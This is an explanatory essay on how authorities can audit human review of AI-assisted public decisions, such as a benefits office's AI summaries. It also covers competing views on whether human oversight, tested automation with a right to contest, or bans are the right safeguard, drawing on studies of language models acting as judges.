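| Report | A few weeks | To publish findings | Most of these bodies, subject to confidentiality |
| Set a deadline | Depends on the changes | To give binding orders | Data protection authorities |
| Sanction | Possibly years of litigation | To fine or to prohibit a use | Data protection authorities, within national limits |

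The tests and reopened files would take 23,850 minutes, or nearly five days of work for the whole team. That is about 2 per cent of the team's review time over a year of 220 working days. This doesn't include the auditor's own preparation.

To map a decision process, the auditor lists each point at which software selects, summarises, scores, drafts or decides, and asks who can change the result. Mapping alone could have settled the question of human control in the Australian aged care audit, because assessors had no power to override the tool. Mapping is easier where agencies publish what they use, but an auditor who relies only on published lists will miss systems. The UK's public register listed more than 100 government systems by November 2025, according to the ICO. In Australia, iTnews reports, the information regulator looked at the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions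 and found that only four disclosed doing so. Nine others mentioned automation without confirming that they used it.

**Logs and screening.** The auditor should first ask the office to stop deleting records, because the AI Act's minimum retention period is normally six months and the Uber investigation took far longer. The auditor then compares the work with the time available. Officials in this office have time to fully review only about 200 of the 1,260 daily cases. The list of files they opened shows which claimants missed out on review, much as the ICO's evidence pointed to the lower-scoring candidates.

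Auditors should interview officials without their managers in the room. An auditor can ask each official when she last rejected the AI's result, what happened afterwards and what she does when she is behind on her work. Watching her handle a few files may reveal that the transcript takes two minutes to open or that the "disagree" button alerts her supervisor. She will probably work more carefully while someone watches, so observation is better for finding obstacles than for measuring her usual attention.

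**Testing and reopening.** The auditor needs these stages if officials had the power and time to review cases but the records don't show whether they reviewed them well. Data protection law lets authorities carry out audits and obtain files, but it doesn't expressly mention placing an invented claimant in an office's live queue. An authority could try ordering the office to run the test itself, under its power to specify how an organisation must comply. The office might challenge such an order, and no authority appears to have tried one for people who review AI output. Agreeing on the test in advance is safer, for example as a condition of the office's contract to buy the tool.

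The published report should give the number of files the auditor examined, how she chose them and what she counted as an error. A binding order should then require a result as well as a procedure. The authority could give the office three months to ensure that an official reads the transcript before every refusal, and then repeat the seeded test. If officials still miss most of the errors, the authority could prohibit the use of AI summaries in refusals. Banning the tool from all cases at once might leave new claimants waiting longer for their first payment.

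A fine makes most sense when the office concealed the problem or ignored the deadline. Fining a public agency takes money from the budget that pays for reviewers and claimants, whereas fining a platform reduces its profits.

### Who answers for the failure

If the audit finds that officials miss nine out of ten omissions like the one in Castell's summary, and the office gave them four minutes a case, the office is responsible. Disciplining the officials would not give their replacements more time. An official deserves discipline if she had the time and the transcript but recorded that she had read page 6 when she had not opened it. Solicitors, judges and arbitrators can also face professional consequences, because they are personally bound by their duties.

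The provider's responsibility depends largely on what it built and what it told the office. It shares the blame if its own tests showed that the tool drops numbers from interviews and it didn't tell the office. If its instructions warned about this and the office never told its officials, more of the blame falls on the office. The AI Act divides the duties along similar lines, but a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's duties too. This division didn't arise for Uber, which used its own software to suspend drivers. The Dutch authority fined both its Dutch company and its American parent.

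Using contractors makes responsibility even harder to assign. The Australian health department awarded contracts worth 1.5 billion Australian dollars to organisations that carry out aged care assessments, according to the ANAO. A contractor can be held responsible for sending an unqualified assessor, but the department wrote the quality terms and could enforce them. If it could pass all responsibility to the contractor, it would have little reason to check the contractor's work.

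Data protection authorities usually fine and issue orders to organisations rather than individuals, so the manager who set the four-minute target may face no consequence. The authority could ask for a named senior official to approve the changes and report on the repeated test. Castell gets her allowance back only if the office or a tribunal changes the decision in her case, so the auditor should also give the office a list of the files it must reopen.

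## Whether human review is the right safeguard to require

When an authority orders the benefits office to review its decisions properly, it assumes that such review is worth having. Some lawyers and judges think a person should make the decision, not just review it. Some researchers think review requirements mostly protect the agencies that adopt AI, while others would rather test the machine and let people contest its results. Campaigners such as Open Rights Group want to keep AI out of some decisions altogether.

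### A person must decide

International human rights law guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers argues that this guarantee requires access to a human judge. The judges she consulted agreed that AI must never replace a human in making final decisions. Some said that family cases need human understanding, or that criminal defendants keep their dignity only if a human determines their guilt. Others said that AI can't give a reasoned decision because it can't reason.

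The argument applies even if software would decide Irene Castell's case correctly more often than any official. Castell could ask an official to justify the decision, and the office could discipline an official who had ignored the evidence, but neither response makes sense with software. Some questions also call for a choice in addition to a finding. Whether Castell's sister gives "help" by standing by depends partly on what the public owes to people who can't safely be left alone. On this view, someone who can answer for that choice has to make it. The researcher Reuben Binns reaches a similar conclusion about decisions that require ethical and contextual analysis.

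Satterthwaite applies the principle to small claims too, because people may depend heavily on small sums. She also does not think that a human signature satisfies it. A machine's summary that plays down some of the evidence can lead a judge to disregard that evidence, and a judge who repeated the machine's work to check it would lose the time it had saved. She calls verification a "myth" for this reason, so she would require much more of the human than most oversight rules do.

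Critics can answer that many human decisions don't live up to this ideal. An official with four minutes per file isn't listening to anyone, and the outcome of an asylum appeal can depend on which judge hears it. Waiting for a human decision can also be unjust. Brazil has more than 80 million cases awaiting judgment, and according to Satterthwaite many people think faster decisions there would justify the risks of using AI.

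Defenders of a human decision can reply that an office should fix hurried review by giving officials more time. They can also argue that a right of *access* to a human judge may not require a human at every stage. If software made the first decision and Castell could take it to a human tribunal, she might still have such access, though this reading protects only the people who reach the tribunal. Satterthwaite herself mentions that some countries are using or considering automated decisions, under a judge's supervision, for high-volume cases such as air passengers' complaints.

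### Oversight as false assurance

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. Of these, 23 are laws or proposed laws, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern two controversial risk assessment tools in the United States. They include a Canadian requirement that a human make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and a Washington State law that allows some uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

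Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although most of the research he reviewed suggests that they can't do it reliably. He also argues that the policies make matters worse by letting agencies adopt faulty tools. A welfare department might hesitate to buy software that is often wrong, but feel free to buy it if an official will check each result. If the official misses an error, the department and the vendor can blame her.

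The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A reviewer with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failures, which protects the system and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Green wants governments to be able to use algorithms, but not to let them decide alone. He proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The agency would publish this explanation and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Under this rule, the benefits office would have to run its seeded tests before sending the first letter, and couldn't use the tool if the reviewers failed.

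In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the phrase "human in the loop". In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A person in that loop can see the effect of her instruction and correct it. A benefits decision has no such feedback, because the letter goes to Castell and the official may never learn what happened next. The paper compares careless use of the phrase to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly their products are.

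Wilson and colleagues ran no experiment, but they cite a survey by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the people and improved it when the AI wasn't. This is a demanding comparison, because a reviewer who uses AI may do worse than the AI alone and still do better than she did without it. But an office that buys a better system can't assume that its reviewers will improve the results further.

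The evidence for human review is more favorable than Green's account suggests. The Wisconsin judge appears to have decided better than the bail algorithm would have, and the child protection teams used their score well. Green's proposal also requires evidence for the new system but not for the practice it would replace. The Los Angeles court granted defective default judgments without any AI, and nobody had to prove beforehand that its four-minute reviews worked. If a tool would halve such errors, people would keep suffering the full number while the court gathered evidence that the tool worked.

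Green's supporters can accept both points and still defend the proposal. Where reviewers improve decisions, the agency should be able to show it and get approval, and a trial of the tool would also reveal how bad the existing process is. Public approval is a less certain safeguard than the evidence. Voters may care little about errors that affect only asylum seekers, and might approve a tool for asylum cases that they would reject for their own pensions.

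### Tested automation with a right to contest

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq considered several justifications for such a right, including accuracy and people's interest in taking part, and concluded that none supports a general right. He proposed instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. Britain's 2025 reform moved in a similar direction by generally permitting automated decisions with safeguards, though it kept stricter rules for health data.

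In statistics, a system is calibrated if its probabilities match actual outcomes. Of the claimants it rates as 70 per cent likely to qualify, about 70 in 100 should. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee. If 70 per cent of all claimants qualify, a system that gives everyone a score of 70 per cent is perfectly calibrated but can't tell Castell from anyone else. A useful right would also have to cover how well the system separates good claims from bad ones, and whether it does so equally well for different groups.

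The best argument for this approach is that officials can focus on cases where someone has complained. The office's reviewers could fully review about 200 disputed cases a day instead of spending four minutes on every file. If the machine is accurate and the people whose cases it gets wrong come forward, this may correct more errors.

How many would have to come forward depends on the machine. Take reviewers who catch 55 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly change 10 per cent of its correct results. If the AI is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, such reviewers raise the share of wrong decisions to 11.75 per cent, so the office would do better to automate even if nobody complained. If the AI is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, the same reviewers reduce errors to 17 per cent. Automation then matches them only if complaints correct a share *a* of the errors such that:

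20% × (1 − a) = 17%

a = 15%

The required share would be higher if claimants could also appeal against the reviewed decisions. Even 15 per cent may be optimistic. In Michigan, appeals corrected at most about a tenth of the wrong fraud findings, and that assumes every appeal succeeded.

Opponents say that a right to contest makes claimants check the office's work, as Robodebt did, and that the people with the most to lose may be too ill or frightened to use it. Supporters can reply that Robodebt would have failed their first condition, because nobody had shown that averaging income produced correct debts. They would also make objecting easy, continue payments while an objection is decided, and use some of the staff time saved by automation to reopen a random sample of uncontested files. An office that automates only to cut staff would not have the staff time for these measures.

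### Language models as judges

Automation with a right to contest is attractive only if a machine can decide cases well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated on OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment used four versions of a simulated war crimes appeal, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

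Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students had behaved the same way, while the judges had responded to sympathy but not to precedent. Posner and Saran tried changing the model's instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but this didn't work. They call GPT-4o a "formalist" judge, meaning one who applies legal rules without considering wider questions of fairness.

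In a second experiment, human judges and AI models decided which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and without error. Posner didn't conclude that the models were better judges, and he asked whether people would "want law students to be judges."

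These experiments show that a model can follow a clear rule and ignore a distraction. For some benefits decisions, that is what the law requires, because Castell shouldn't lose her allowance for being unlikeable. But only 31 judges took part, about eight for each of the four versions of one case. Their response to sympathy may have reflected either bias or a sense of justice that the precedent left out, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

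The tests also give the system the facts, whereas benefits offices have to find them. If the AI's summary wrongly implies that Castell needs help on two days a week, a system that applies the law perfectly will still use the four-day rule to stop her allowance. A decision that follows the law on paper is therefore no evidence that the system has understood the claimant's circumstances. Posner adds that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so a well-argued letter doesn't prove that it understood them either.

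Models have also done badly on more realistic legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how several of them performed on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. Their factual correctness averaged 72 per cent, but their legal reasoning was less than 40 per cent accurate. Their written judgments named the wrong judicial panels and cited provisions that don't exist. One examiner commented that a judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". When the researchers had another language model mark the answers, its grades differed substantially from the human examiners', so an office shouldn't rely on a second AI to certify the first. Newer models would probably score higher, but confirming that would require running the exam again.

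Many legal questions have no clear rule. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models for the legally reasonable amount of 25 things, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a home or how many days a government may detain an immigrant in order to remove them. They put each question to each model 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people, asking about half for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount.

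The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models also tended to favour governments and corporations more than people did, and their answers were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues describe these results as suggestive. The questions included no facts about a particular case, and the models had to answer with a number and no reasoning, so they might behave differently with a full case file.

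Even so, the uniformity matters for an office that would use one model for every claim. When officials disagree about what counts as "help", they treat similar claimants differently. This is unfair, but the disagreement can also alert a manager or tribunal that the question is open. Using a model that always gives the same answer would remove the inconsistency, but also the warning it provides.

Consistency may also disappear when the parties argue their cases. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 appeal cases in which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and 20 set-ups of these and other models acted as judges. Because the original judges had disagreed, the experiment measures what changes a model's decision, not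 whether the decision is right.

With every judge model, the stronger advocate won more often, typically between 58 and 71 per cent of the time depending on the model. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the strongest won between 63 per cent and over 90 per cent of the time. In a follow-up test, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, which changed the winner in between 11 and 58 per cent of trials. Most models' decisions varied much less when they received the same case repeatedly without any arguments.

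A fair hearing requires some openness to argument, because a judge whom nobody can persuade has prejudged the case. A model that seems hard to persuade may also be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. The smallest effect of advocacy came from a set-up that often showed no clear preference for either side's case, which suggests that its decisions were partly guesses. The order of the arguments, however, should not affect the decision. Suttle and Lillis didn't test human judges in the same way, and human judges have their own bias toward what they hear first, so the results don't show that people would do better.

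An office could use this finding as an easy check by running each contested file twice, once with Castell's statement first and once with the office's evidence first, and sending the file to an official if the answers differ. If the office always put its own evidence first, it would get consistent results but never find out that the order had decided some of them. The check wouldn't catch a fact missing from both versions.

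### Keeping AI out of some decisions

Open Rights Group's call for a ban on AI in immigration decisions is easiest to defend for asylum. Suppose police have detained a woman twice, but an AI summary of her case leaves out the second detention and Britain refuses her claim. She may be sent back to the same police, and that may be impossible to reverse. If they arrest her again, the caseworker who reviewed the summary will probably never hear of it, so neither the caseworker nor the software's developer will learn from the mistake.

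Satterthwaite supports similar limits, saying that states should never use predictive analytics as a basis for prosecution or detention. She also cites the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who recommended that states ban AI applications that can't fully comply with human rights law and suspend the use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist. Green likewise says that human oversight can't justify an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is badly suited to the decision.

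A ban also has drawbacks. Caseworkers, too, overlook things in long transcripts, and claimants may wait years for an answer. A broad ban could remove a search tool that helps caseworkers find the right country policy, and it might lead staff to hide other uses of AI. If a caseworker pastes a transcript into a chatbot on her own phone, an auditor has no log to check. In a 2023 survey by UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, up to 44 per cent of judges and other judicial staff had used AI for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had issued guidelines.

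Campaigners can answer that secret use is a reason to enforce a ban, and that backlogs call for more caseworkers. They can also propose a narrow ban, which could cover machine-written summaries and recommendations given to the decision-maker but allow transcription that staff check. It could also let claimants use AI. AsyLex, a Swiss non-profit organisation, uses an AI assistant to help asylum seekers prepare case files and draft complaints to UN bodies.

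A temporary ban is close to Green's proposal, since the Home Office could end it by proving that its summaries were safe. A permanent ban needs a reason that would hold whatever the tests showed, such as the belief that only a person may decide whether another person's fear is well founded.

### What divides the four positions

Much of the dispute between Green and the defenders of review is about whether reviewers reduce error, which can be tested in a particular office. A reference panel could judge the AI's output and the official's decision on each file without knowing which is which, so nobody would have to receive an unreviewed decision. In the earlier example with an AI that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, 200 files would probably be enough to show that reviewers increased the error rate. With an AI that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, distinguishing the reviewers' three-point improvement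 from chance would take roughly 1,000 files.

An office can also measure whether people use their right to contest, by counting objections and reopening a random sample of uncontested decisions. It could send half the claimants a standard letter that meets the legal requirements and the other half a letter that asks directly how many days a week they need help. If the second letter led many more of the people whose cases the machine had decided wrongly to contest, the case for automation with a right to contest would be stronger.

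No such test can settle whether a decision needs a human to be legitimate. Green cites studies in which people found decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, but these feelings are a poor guide to legitimacy. Pakistan's Supreme Court, which Satterthwaite quotes, said in 2025 that legitimacy comes from "the belief that a fellow human has truly listened". A signature can create that belief when nobody has listened, so an office with nominal oversight might score well in a survey. Satterthwaite also wouldn't have to change her mind if people grew used to machines, because she is defending a right, which doesn't depend on what people prefer.

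Legitimacy matters most where accuracy can't be tested, such as when qualified officials disagree about whether standing by counts as "help". Posner accepts that AI models apply clear rules well, but says of such close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."
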